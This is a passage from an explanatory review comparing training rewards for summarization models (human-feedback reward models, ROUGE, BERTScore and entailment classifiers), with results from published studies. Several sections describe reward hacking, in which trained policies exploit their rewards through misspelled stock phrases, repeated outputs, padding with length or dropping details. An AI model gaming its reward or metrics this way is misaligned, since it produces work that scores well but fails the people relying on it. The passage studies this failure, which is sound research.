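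*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a later study, helps separate the two explanations. Its labelers were trained and closely monitored by the researchers. On TL;DR, they gave simple copying low ratings, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' labelers had preferred the first three sentences to the reference 97% of the time, which suggests that the earlier labelers were taking a shortcut. On CNN/Daily Mail, however, the trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences to the reference. This preference was often reasonable. In 20 cases where it was strong, the researchers found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article.

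Ziegler and colleagues did not train a policy on ROUGE, so their study can't show whether human judgements or ROUGE is the better training target. But it shows that the labelers' judgements need checking as much as an automatic score does.

### OpenAI's 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues kept the general method but collected the labels much more carefully. They collected comparisons in large batches, gave labelers regular feedback and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of two-way comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

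Training had three stages:

1. Labelers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.
2. The researchers took a supervised summarizer, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it to predict the labelers' choices with the same formula that Böhm and colleagues used.
3. They trained a policy with PPO on that number minus a KL penalty, starting from the supervised model.

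In the main test, labelers chose between a model's summary and the one the Reddit poster had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred those of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements about 70% of the time. In a separate test, labelers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries a perfect score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries. The largest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information a summary includes.

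These results compare human feedback with imitation, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the training method and how much from the quality of the new data. The supervised models imitated summaries by Reddit users, while the feedback policies benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. The labelers could have spent those hours writing better summaries to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test this. The reinforcement learning for the larger policy also took the equivalent of about 320 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

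A model that beats Reddit users' summaries may still lose to good human writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), crowd raters compared human summaries with those of five recent language models. The human summaries won between 66% and 90% of the comparisons. The models' summaries were polished but less informative.

### ROUGE as a target

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N selection to compare ROUGE with learned rewards as optimization targets. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and kept the one that scored highest under either ROUGE or one of three learned reward models. Labelers then compared the chosen summary with the reference summary.

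With ROUGE, summary quality peaked at a smaller N and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models. Increasing N further made the summaries worse.

People preferred the summaries trained on human judgements, even though ROUGE used the reference summaries and the reward models did not. Relying on the reference also limits ROUGE, because a summary identical to the reference gets a perfect score even though labelers would judge it no better than the reference. A reward model can score a summary higher than the reference if the summary covers the post better.

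Best-of-N is a milder test than reinforcement learning and is unlikely to select fragments like those that made Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-trained summaries hard to read. Stiennon and colleagues found that, for learned rewards, best-of-N and reinforcement learning gave similar quality at the same average reward. They did not train a policy on ROUGE, so we don't know whether this also holds for ROUGE.

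More recent studies have tried ROUGE rewards on newer models, with mixed results on automatic scores. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), a ROUGE-trained model scored lower than a supervised one on ROUGE itself, but did as well or better on measures of similarity and topic. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) found that, for summarizing conversations, training on a combined reward for ROUGE, BERTScore and length led to better scores on standard metrics than supervised training did. These scores don't show which summaries readers would prefer.

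### ROUGE as an evaluator

A score can be a bad training target and still be useful for comparing finished summaries. Stiennon and colleagues tested this separately by checking how often the summary that scored higher on each measure was also the one a labeler chose. Random guessing would match the labeler 50% of the time. Both summaries in each comparison came from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model.

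| Summaries compared | ROUGE | Picking the longer summary | 6.7B reward model | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the supervised model | 57% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| From the human-feedback policy | 50% | 56% | 62% | 60% |

On the policy's summaries, ROUGE was no better than chance at predicting which one labelers preferred, and picking the longer summary worked better. ROUGE's accuracy fell because the comparisons had become harder. Goodhart's law does not explain the fall, because nobody had trained the policy on ROUGE. The reward model's agreement with labelers also fell by about 7 points, and labelers' agreement with each other fell by about 10. ROUGE had started only 7 points above chance, so a drop similar to the reward model's was enough to bring it down to chance.

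ROUGE scores also did not reflect the improvement between models. On TL;DR, the human-feedback policies had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, although labelers clearly preferred their summaries.

The reward models could also detect errors that ROUGE-1 can't. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. A swap that only reorders the words leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged.

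The quality of the references probably explains part of ROUGE's poor results. Chang and colleagues found that with good references, BLEU, another overlap score, agreed with human judgements about as often as strong reward models did, though they tested answers to general instructions rather than summaries. BLEU worked best for writing and code, and poorly for mathematics, where equivalent answers can look very different.

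### How much of the preference was for length

The human-feedback policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, so labelers may have been responding partly to length. To estimate this effect, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which policies had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths. When they set the lengths equal in this model, the preference for the human-feedback policies' summaries over the references fell by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger policy. Length explained about a third of the gap between that policy and the supervised model of the same size.

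This correction may remove too much. All the summaries had to fit within 48 tokens, and a summary that uses the available space to include another important fact is better. However, the reward model overvalued length. Labelers edited some summaries to improve them, and other labelers judged the edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

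*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) independently found a similar pattern after training Pythia, a family of open models, on the same comparisons. With GPT-3.5 rather than a person as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the references nearly 80% of the time. The policy wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, but it also did better than that model at similar relative lengths. Longer summaries won more often, which could reflect better coverage or a bias in the judge.

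If length isn't tightly limited, readers can rate a model trained on a learned reward below one trained on ROUGE. Li and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models to write long answers to general questions. One policy was trained on a reward model learned from human preferences, and it soon began filling the maximum length. Its answers averaged 710 words, against 182 for the policy trained on ROUGE-L. GPT-4 gave the long answers some of the highest grades in the study. But when four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them, the long answers averaged 2.55 out of 5, and the ROUGE-L policy's averaged 3.31. The untrained model averaged 3.21, so training on ROUGE-L barely improved the ratings, while training on the preference reward lowered them.

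### Over-optimized learned rewards

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of over-optimizing a learned reward by training several policies against an earlier reward model with different KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, labelers' preference for the summaries first rose and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

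One policy ended up at a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model, while the final policies stayed below 20. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of other posts use much the same phrases and often end in "pls halp". They are badly written, but they still convey roughly what each post is about, unlike the garbled end of the Jenson Button summary.

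The same problem has come up repeatedly since:

- Two of Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs reached a higher reward than the others, but their summaries beat the references less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun to run words together without spaces.
- In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), early policies raised their reward with empty lines, random characters and unfinished words.
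- *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a large reward model in place of human labelers on TL;DR. After training with a variant of GRPO, win rates against the references ranged from 21% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to 90% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.
- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a general-purpose language model, describes a first training recipe whose results peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The final recipe included a penalty on answer length, and its quality rose throughout training.

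Over-optimization is therefore not specific to ROUGE. Unlike ROUGE, though, a learned reward can be retrained on labels for the policy's latest outputs. Retraining is expensive and the gains are modest. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

### Accuracy within an overall judgement

A single overall preference also combines qualities that can conflict. Stiennon and colleagues told labelers to give more weight to capturing the essence of a post and to clarity than to accuracy. In one deliberately difficult example, a woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary wrongly says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but misses most of what the post is about. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary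 and three the accurate one.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) argue that human preference data often fails to reflect factual errors, even when annotators are asked to consider them. They used automatic metrics instead of people to choose between summaries. A model wrote two similarly worded summaries of a text, and the pair went into the training data only if two factuality metrics both scored the same summary higher. This improved factuality across models from several generations, according to other automatic metrics. Automatic scores can therefore still be useful for a specific quality like factual consistency, which people may neglect when they judge a summary as a whole.

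## Do rewards based on word embeddings avoid the faults of ROUGE?

Rewards based on word embeddings avoid some of ROUGE's faults. They give credit for synonyms, which ROUGE can't do, and in the main summarization experiment, training with one led to much less repetition than training with a ROUGE reward. But a summary can get a name or a number wrong, or reverse the meaning of a statement, and still lose very little of its score.

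### How BERTScore works

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a word or a text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) took its vectors from BERT and related language models. These models use the whole sentence to compute each word's vector, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences.

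BERTScore measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. If all vectors have length 1, the cosine is simply their product x · y. For a reference with k words and a generated text with m words, the formulas are

recall R = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

precision P = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

where xᵢ is the vector of a reference word and yⱼ the vector of a generated word. Recall finds the best match for each reference word and averages the similarities. Precision does the same for each generated word. F combines the two in the same way as ROUGE's F1.

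Suppose the reference is "police arrested two men" and the summary is "officers detained suspects". The similarities in this table are invented for illustration.

| | officers | detained | suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| police | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| arrested | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| two | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| men | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, so recall is their average, 0.725. The highest values in the columns are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, so precision is their average, 0.833. F is 0.775, whereas ROUGE-1 is 0 because the texts have no word in common.

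The matching is greedy, so several words can share the same best match. Here "two" and "men" both match "suspects". A summary could therefore raise its score by repeating a word that matches well. If it began "officers officers", precision would rise to 0.85 and F to 0.783. ROUGE would not reward the second "officers", because it counts each word of the reference only once. With real vectors this loophole is smaller, because repeating a word changes the context and therefore the vectors.

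Zhang and colleagues also offer two adjustments. One gives more weight to words that occur in few references, so that "Leeds" counts for more than "in". The other stretches the scale, because even unrelated sentences score well above 0. It replaces each score with (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. This makes scores easier to read but doesn't change which text scores higher.

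A simpler method computes one vector for each text and takes the cosine between the two. It doesn't need to match every word, so it can accept a looser paraphrase. But it can't give extra weight to important words, an ability that Zhang and colleagues count as an advantage of matching word by word.

### BERTScore and ROUGE as rewards for the same summarizer

Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore's F as rewards, leaving out BERTScore's weighting for rare words. They first trained a summarizer by imitation, then continued with the self-critical loss, with and without the mixed loss of Paulus and colleagues. They used CNN/Daily Mail and Gigaword, which pairs short news texts with one-sentence summaries.

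| Training after imitation | CNN/Daily Mail BERTScore | CNN/Daily Mail ROUGE-L | Gigaword BERTScore | Gigaword ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.77 | 29.46 | 65.78 | 40.77 |
| ROUGE | 60.11 | 33.89 | 61.46 | 42.73 |
| ROUGE and imitation | 61.38 | 33.07 | 66.50 | 42.72 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE | 65.01 | 33.61 | 66.48 | 42.95 |
| BERTScore and imitation | 66.64 | 31.28 | 67.02 | 42.29 |
| BERTScore | 66.93 | 30.96 | 67.06 | 41.73 |

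As expected, training on each reward raised that reward's own score the most or nearly the most. Training on ROUGE alone lowered BERTScore on both datasets, while training on BERTScore alone raised ROUGE-L by 1.5 points on CNN/Daily Mail and by 1.0 on Gigaword. The BERTScore policy therefore did not increase its reward by moving away from the words of the references.

Crowd workers then compared summaries of 500 randomly chosen texts. They saw the source but not the reference, and picked the more relevant summary and the more fluent one, or called a tie. On CNN/Daily Mail, they preferred the BERTScore model to the model trained on ROUGE and imitation by 48.7% to 38.5% for relevance and by 54.0% to 31.7% for fluency. On Gigaword, they preferred it by 45.4% to 27.2% for relevance and by 45.4% to 28.8% for fluency.

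Repetition probably explains much of this preference. In the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, 67% of five-word sequences from the model trained on ROUGE and imitation were repeats, compared with 22% from the BERTScore model. Paulus and colleagues had blocked repeated sequences when their summarizer was in use, but Li, Lei and colleagues did not, because they wanted to see what each reward had taught the model. Their raters therefore compared the BERTScore model with a ROUGE model that was much more repetitive than the one Paulus and colleagues' raters had liked.

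BERTScore did not reduce repetition in every setting. On Gigaword, the share of repeated words was 20% with BERTScore and imitation, compared with 12% with ROUGE and imitation and 7% with BERTScore alone.

### What the comparison leaves out

The raters preferred summaries from the model trained with a BERTScore reward to those from the model trained with a ROUGE reward, but they never saw summaries from the model trained only by imitation. The only evidence that people would prefer the BERTScore model to the imitation-only model is its small rise in ROUGE-L. Li, Lei and colleagues also published no repetition figures for the imitation-only model, so we can't tell whether ROUGE training caused the repetition or failed to remove it.

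They also argue that training on BERTScore, unlike training on ROUGE, produces readable text without any imitation loss. The ratings are consistent with this, but the policy had already learned to write by imitation before reinforcement learning began.

The BERTScore model's summaries used more new wording. On CNN/Daily Mail, 41% of their five-word sequences did not occur in the article, compared with 21% for the model trained on ROUGE and imitation. New wording can be a good paraphrase or an invention, and nobody checked the summaries for faithfulness.

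The published samples show both useful and useless changes. In one, the model replaced "down" with "drops" in a headline about a stock index, which made the headline grammatical and raised its BERTScore from 70.0 to 73.9. In another, it wrote that a cyclist "wins victory" where a second model had kept the usual "takes victory". The near-synonym lowered BERTScore from 91.56 to 91.41 and ROUGE-L by almost 12 points.

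A third sample contains a duplicated word. The source reports that finance ministers urged Swedes to vote for adopting the euro. Three models wrote almost the same summary with different endings:

| Ending of the summary | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| "vote yes to euro" | 96.63 |
| "vote yes to euro euro" | 95.05 |
| "vote yes to adopting euro" | 90.38 |

The duplicate lowered BERTScore by 1.6 points, but adding the correct word "adopting", which was in the source but not in the reference, lowered it by 6.3 points. A policy choosing between the last two endings would get more reward for the duplicate.

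### Wrong names, numbers and negations

Partial credit for similar words helps "officers" match "police", but it also helps one racing driver's name match another's. Suppose a summary and its reference both have 50 words and differ only in one name, and the two names have a similarity of 0.8. If the other words' vectors don't change, BERTScore falls by 0.2/50, or 0.004. ROUGE-1 falls by 0.02, five times as much. Opposites also tend to score as similar, because they often occur in the same contexts. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) found an average BERTScore of 0.85 for translations with one word changed to reverse the sentiment.

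In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) tested whether metrics score a true paraphrase higher than a false near-copy, as a good metric should. They made two versions of each human summary in a set written for CNN/Daily Mail articles. One was a paraphrase, made by translating the summary into another language and back. The other kept the original wording except for an error, such as a wrong number, name or pronoun, an added or removed negation, or scrambled word order.

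BERTScore scored a correct paraphrase above a text with an error in 59.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. ROUGE did so in only 18.5%, because paraphrasing reduces word overlap with the reference far more than the error does. An entailment model used as a score reached 86.4%. In one example from the translation tests, the reference says that President George W. Bush believes in markets but has called for voluntary action. BERTScore gave 0.980 to a correct paraphrase and 0.982 to a copy that calls Bush "she".

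This test is deliberately hard, and it doesn't show that BERTScore ignores such errors. Chen and Eger note that recent metrics were mostly over 95% accurate in other researchers' easier test, which compared a translation with a damaged version of itself. BERTScore usually falls when an error is added to an otherwise unchanged text, but a change in wording can easily have a larger effect. A policy's samples differ in both wording and facts, so a false summary worded like the reference can get a higher reward than a true one worded differently.

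BERTScore can also fail to penalize missing text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, cut words off the end of CNN/Daily Mail summaries and scored the rest against ten other human summaries of each article. As they cut more, recall fell, but precision rose enough to keep F from decreasing. They suspect this happened because summaries of the same article resemble each other most at the beginning. BERTScore did fall when they shortened single-sentence translations, where the two human versions were nearly identical. They recommend giving recall more weight than precision, but recall alone would be a poor reward because it also failed their test for copying the source.

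Data-to-text systems, which turn tables or records into sentences, give similar results. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that most scores did not detect dropped names or added random text. BERTScore did handle one harmless change well, which was writing numbers as words.

### Did trained policies exploit these weaknesses?

None of these training experiments found a policy raising its BERTScore by inserting wrong names or negations. Such errors usually lower the score slightly, so the reward does little to encourage them. Training is more likely to leave factual errors uncorrected. Li, Lei and colleagues' study would have missed this because its raters judged relevance and fluency.

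The most direct search for exploits comes from machine translation. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models on several scores in turn. For each source sentence the model proposed 12 translations, and training shifted probability towards the ones that scored higher. Two of the scores led to collapse:

- BLEURT is a network trained to predict human ratings. From English to German, the policy learned to answer very different sentences with the same garbled hotel review. Two versions of it made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations.
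- BARTScore uses the probability that a language model gives to a text. From German to English, the policy's most frequent outputs were strings of the word "Mallorca!".

Training on BERTScore stayed stable. In English-to-German translation, it raised both BERTScore and BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, by 0.7%. COMET, another score trained on human ratings, rose by 4.6%. Rewarding BERTScore and BLEURT together also stopped the model from producing the hotel reviews, probably because the reviews match almost nothing in an unrelated reference.

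This is good evidence that BERTScore is harder to exploit than BLEURT or BARTScore. But the BERTScore run reached its best score after 100 steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT, so the policy had not changed much by then. Yan and colleagues also judged the translations mainly by other automatic scores, and they warn that this can't reveal a flaw that all the scores share.

Results are less favorable for newer models writing longer answers. Li, Chang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that training with ROUGE-L rewards lowered the grades GPT-4 gave their models' answers, also trained the same models on BERTScore. The 3-billion-parameter model's reward rose by 0.25 during training, but its average human rating hardly changed, going from 3.21 to 3.23 out of 5, and its grade from GPT-4 fell from 3.59 to 3.49. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's grade from GPT-4 fell from 3.21 to 2.47, lower than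 with ROUGE-L.

The answers were often generic. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, the models trained on BERTScore and ROUGE-L tended to define each technology instead. A definition contains the right vocabulary, so it can resemble the reference without doing what the user asked. The model trained on BERTScore again repeated itself less than the one trained on ROUGE-L. Repeats made up 4.6% of its word pairs, about the same as before training, compared with 8.6% for the ROUGE-L model.

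### Rewarding the type and topic of a question

Another kind of semantic reward checks specific parts of the meaning. Yadav, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Abstractive Question Summarization with Question-aware Semantic Rewards*, shortened long health questions from the public to one question each. They trained two BERT-based classifiers, one to identify the type of question, such as dosage or treatment, and the other to mark the words that name its topic. The reward compares the classifiers' results for the generated question with those for the reference, giving 40% of the weight to type and 60% to topic. The training loss combined this reward with imitation, which had a weight of 5%.

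This study includes a human comparison with a supervised model, which Li, Lei and colleagues left out. Two experts in medical informatics judged 50 summaries from each of two datasets, and the table gives the average of their counts.

| Dataset | Model | Incorrect | Acceptable | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeQSum | Supervised | 23 | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| MeQSum | With both rewards | 11 | 12.5 | 26.5 |
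| MATINF | Supervised | 10.5 | 15 | 24.5 |
| MATINF | With both rewards | 10 | 9.5 | 30.5 |

One person wanted to know which company makes the drug bromocriptine. The supervised model generated "what is bromocriptine?", while the model trained with both rewards generated a question about which company makes it and how much it costs.

The improvement on MeQSum is large, but it depended on the researchers' labels for the type and topic of each question. Using the labels as additional training tasks raised the supervised model's ROUGE-L from 46.52 to 47.34. Using them for the rewards raised it to 48.19, while a plain ROUGE-L reward raised it only to 46.90. The experts did not rate the models trained with the additional tasks or the ROUGE reward, so their ratings don't show how much of the benefit came from the rewards and how much from the labels.

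### Comparing whole texts

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used one vector per text as a GRPO reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions from the Italian medical school entrance exam and explain its answers. A small network turned each explanation into a vector, and the reward was

4 × [cos(explanation, reference) − cos(explanation, average)]

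where "average" is the mean vector of a random set of texts from the dataset. They subtracted the second cosine because explanations all resemble one another to some extent. This also reduces the reward for a bland text that would fit any question. The factor of 4 spreads the result over roughly 0 to 1. It matters because the total reward also includes one point each for a correct answer and the right format, and a further reward for showing some reasoning.

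Three language models compared the explanations in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The model trained with the similarity reward scored 1554, compared with 1507 when ROUGE-L replaced similarity and 1542 when both were used. A 47-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. The two rewards gave nearly the same accuracy on the exam questions, 58.1% and 58.0%.

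No people rated the explanations, and language models used as judges may, like the reward, give higher scores to text that sounds like an expert's explanation. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could still exploit the reward in unforeseen ways.

Several studies use similar rewards. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore as one of four rewards for a character's replies. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) rewards similarity between whole texts, but only above a threshold, set at the similarity the model had already reached through supervised training. With a threshold of 0.7, a similarity of 0.85 gives a reward of 0.5.

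*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies Pappone and colleagues' formula, with a factor of 2, to statements that summarize a group's shared position, aiming to preserve their meaning when someone has hidden malicious instructions in the input. Reversing the position would be a serious failure, so the reward needs to detect negation. The study computes its vectors with MPNet. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) offers a partial remedy, a negation-aware version of MPNet that was much more sensitive to negation than the original and about as sensitive to dropped, repeated and swapped words.

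## Do entailment rewards make summaries more faithful?

Entailment rewards make summaries more faithful, at least when news articles are summarized in one sentence. In the main experiment, training with an entailment reward raised the share of summaries that human raters judged fully supported by the article from 27% to 57%. Part of the improvement came from leaving details out, though, and a small model trained with the same reward wrote summaries half the usual length.

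One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first should also accept the second. "Police arrested two men in Leeds" entails "police made arrests in Leeds" but not "police arrested two burglars". An entailment score comes from an entailment model, a classifier that estimates the probability that one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). When the score serves as a reward, the hypothesis is the generated summary, and the premise can be either the reference summary or the article.

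### The reference as the premise

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used the reference. They trained a summarizer on CNN/Daily Mail, scored each sentence of its output against the whole reference, and averaged the probabilities. Because very short sentences can get misleadingly high scores, they also multiplied the average by a length ratio:

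reward = average entailment probability × (words in summary / words in reference)

With a 50-word reference, a 10-word summary with an average probability of 0.9 gets a reward of only 0.18, while a 50-word summary with a probability of 0.6 gets 0.60. This removes the incentive to write too little. However, the formula has no upper limit, so it creates an incentive to write too much. A 100-word summary with a probability of 0.6 would get 1.20.

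Pasunuru and Bansal also tried the full article as the premise, but this worked less well, most likely because their classifier was trained on pairs of short texts. They justified using the reference summary as the premise by reasoning that the article entails the reference, so anything that follows from the reference also follows from the article.

This fails when the reference contains details that the article doesn't, as most XSum references do. A summary that repeats such a detail gets full credit for it, while a correct statement from the article loses reward if the reference omits it. The problem was probably milder for Pasunuru and Bansal, because CNN/Daily Mail references stay closer to their articles.

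An entailment score is also a weak measure of whether a summary covers the main points, so they combined it with ROUGE. They used ROUGE as the reward for one batch of training examples and entailment for the next. Adding the two rewards together would have required choosing a weight for each. In their best version, the ROUGE reward gave extra weight to words that another classifier had marked as important.

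The summaries' average entailment score rose only slightly, from 27.2% with imitation only to 29.0% with the entailment reward. More than half of that gain also appeared with a ROUGE reward, which ignores entailment and gave 28.2%. METEOR rose more clearly, from 18.27 to 20.15, but it favors recall, so the length ratio may have helped by encouraging longer summaries.

Human raters compared the combined model with an earlier supervised summarizer on 100 articles. They preferred the combined model for relevance by 55 to 34 and for readability by 54 to 33, with the rest tied. The relevance question covered importance, correctness and redundancy together, so the ratings don't show whether the summaries became more faithful.

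### The article as the premise

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, scored summaries against the article itself, so a bad reference could no longer distort the reward. Their 11-billion-parameter classifier reads the article and the summary and outputs "1" if the article entails the summary and "0" if it doesn't. The reward is the log-probability of "1". The policy receives it only at the end-of-summary token, because the classifier is meant for complete sentences.

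The full reward for a summary y of an article x is

r = (1 − α) × log P(entailed | x, y) + α × log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

where p(y) is the policy's probability for the summary and p₀(y) is the starting model's. The second term is the usual KL penalty, written as a negative reward. Dividing everything by 1 − α gives the formula from the first section, with β = α / (1 − α).

Roit and colleagues trained two versions, one with a lighter penalty (α = 0.1, or β = 0.11) and one with a heavier penalty (α = 0.2, or β = 0.25). The version with the heavier penalty also sampled at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1, which makes the samples less varied, so the differences between the two versions don't come from the penalty alone.

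Because the reward is a logarithm, it increases most when the policy fixes summaries to which the classifier assigns a very low probability of entailment. Raising that probability from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to the logarithm, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds only 0.1. With the lighter version of the penalty, making a summary 100 times more probable than it was at the start cancels the reward gained by raising the classifier's probability from 60% to 100%.

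The policy was a T5 model, also with 11 billion parameters, that had first learned to summarize XSum articles by imitation. Reinforcement learning then ran for 20,000 steps and needed no reference summaries. As in PPO, a second network supplied the baseline.

### Results on XSum

Roit and colleagues also tried simpler ways of using the same classifier. In one, they removed every training example whose reference summary the classifier rejected and trained by imitation on the remaining 60%. The table compares this with reinforcement learning. The last three columns give the share of "yes" answers from human raters.

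| Training | Entailed, according to the classifier | ROUGE-1 | Average words | Fully supported | Captures main idea | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Imitation on filtered data | 74.5% | 43.8 | 20.7 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, heavier penalty | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, lighter penalty | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
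| None (human-written references) | – | – | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

Three raters judged each summary of 100 test articles. They answered yes-or-no questions and were told to answer "no" for any slight flaw, which may partly explain why their support figures are so much lower than the classifier's.

The entailment reward clearly made the summaries more faithful. The lighter version doubled the share that raters considered fully supported. A difference of 29 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance even if each summary counted only once. The published margins of error, about 5 or 6 points, are somewhat too narrow because they were calculated as if three ratings of the same summary were independent. Q², a question-answering score not used in training, also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8.

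Reinforcement learning also made much better use of the classifier than filtering. Filtering removes bad examples but doesn't teach the model which of its own sentences the classifier would reject. In another variant, Roit and colleagues trained the model with a label showing whether each reference was entailed, then always used the "entailed" label when generating summaries. The classifier accepted 71.6% of the resulting summaries.

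The fall in ROUGE-1 does not mean the summaries got worse here. Raters found an even smaller share of the references fully supported than of the imitation model's summaries, so a more faithful policy had to move away from the references. Raters also found 98.7% of the new summaries comprehensible, compared with 99.0% before, so readability did not collapse as it did when Paulus and colleagues used a ROUGE reward.

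The improvement in the last two columns surprised Roit and colleagues, since nothing in the reward favors the main idea. Some of the improvement probably comes from the questions raters were asked. They had to answer "no" on conciseness if a summary included any detail that wasn't central to the article, so leaving out details could only help, and the main-idea question covered only the central point. The ratings show that the policy kept the central point more often, but not whether readers lost useful secondary information.

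### Changes that turned a rejection into an acceptance

To see how the policy was earning its reward, Roit and colleagues followed the summaries of 200 articles through training with the heavier penalty. They saved a summary of each article every 4,000 steps and selected 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed from one summary to the next. Most verdicts changed only once, from "not entailed" to "entailed". The researchers then sorted the changes by type, and some cases had more than one:

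- In 27 cases, the new summary dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or a reason.
- In 16 cases, it made a different claim.
- In 13 cases, it replaced a specific detail with a broader one. Two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth".
- In 8 cases, it replaced one participant or detail with another.

The policy usually kept the main clause and edited the details. Dropping or broadening a false detail corrects an error, but the reward is just as high if the detail was true. An article that entails a sentence also entails that sentence without its place or date, so cutting a detail rarely lowers the reward. The counts don't show how many of the 27 dropped details were false.

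The published examples are also hard to interpret. The classifier rejects a summary that says police arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a three-year-old boy died at a water park. It accepts the next version, which leaves out the suspicion of manslaughter but also changes the boy's age to four, so the different result may have come from the age.

In other runs, a lighter penalty again produced shorter summaries. Roit and colleagues also attribute this to the policy including fewer details to avoid mistakes.

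### Errors the reward could not detect

The raters marked the unsupported phrase whenever they rejected a summary. A majority of raters rejected 39 of the lighter version's 100 summaries. In 28 of these, the error was a small addition, mostly a name, number, place or role that was not in the article. Another five contradicted the article, and five contained major inventions.

The reward model had accepted most of the small additions. For example, one article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues say he was an ambassador, so the detail has some basis in fact but is not faithful to the article. They suspect that the classifier sometimes relies on what it learned in its own training instead of only on the article.

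Removing an error that the classifier accepts does not increase the reward. The entailment rate had already reached 94.7%, so the reward could rise very little, even though raters still found fault with a large share of the summaries. Further progress would have to come mainly from a better classifier.

### Comparison with human feedback

Roit and colleagues also trained a policy on Reddit TL;DR and compared its outputs with published summaries from the human-feedback model of Stiennon and colleagues, using only automatic metrics.

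| Model | Entailed, according to the classifier | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 94.1% | 74.3 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| Entailment reward | 99.4% | 77.6 | 36.6 | 26.6 |
| Human feedback | 94.6% | 74.2 | 33.7 | 37.1 |

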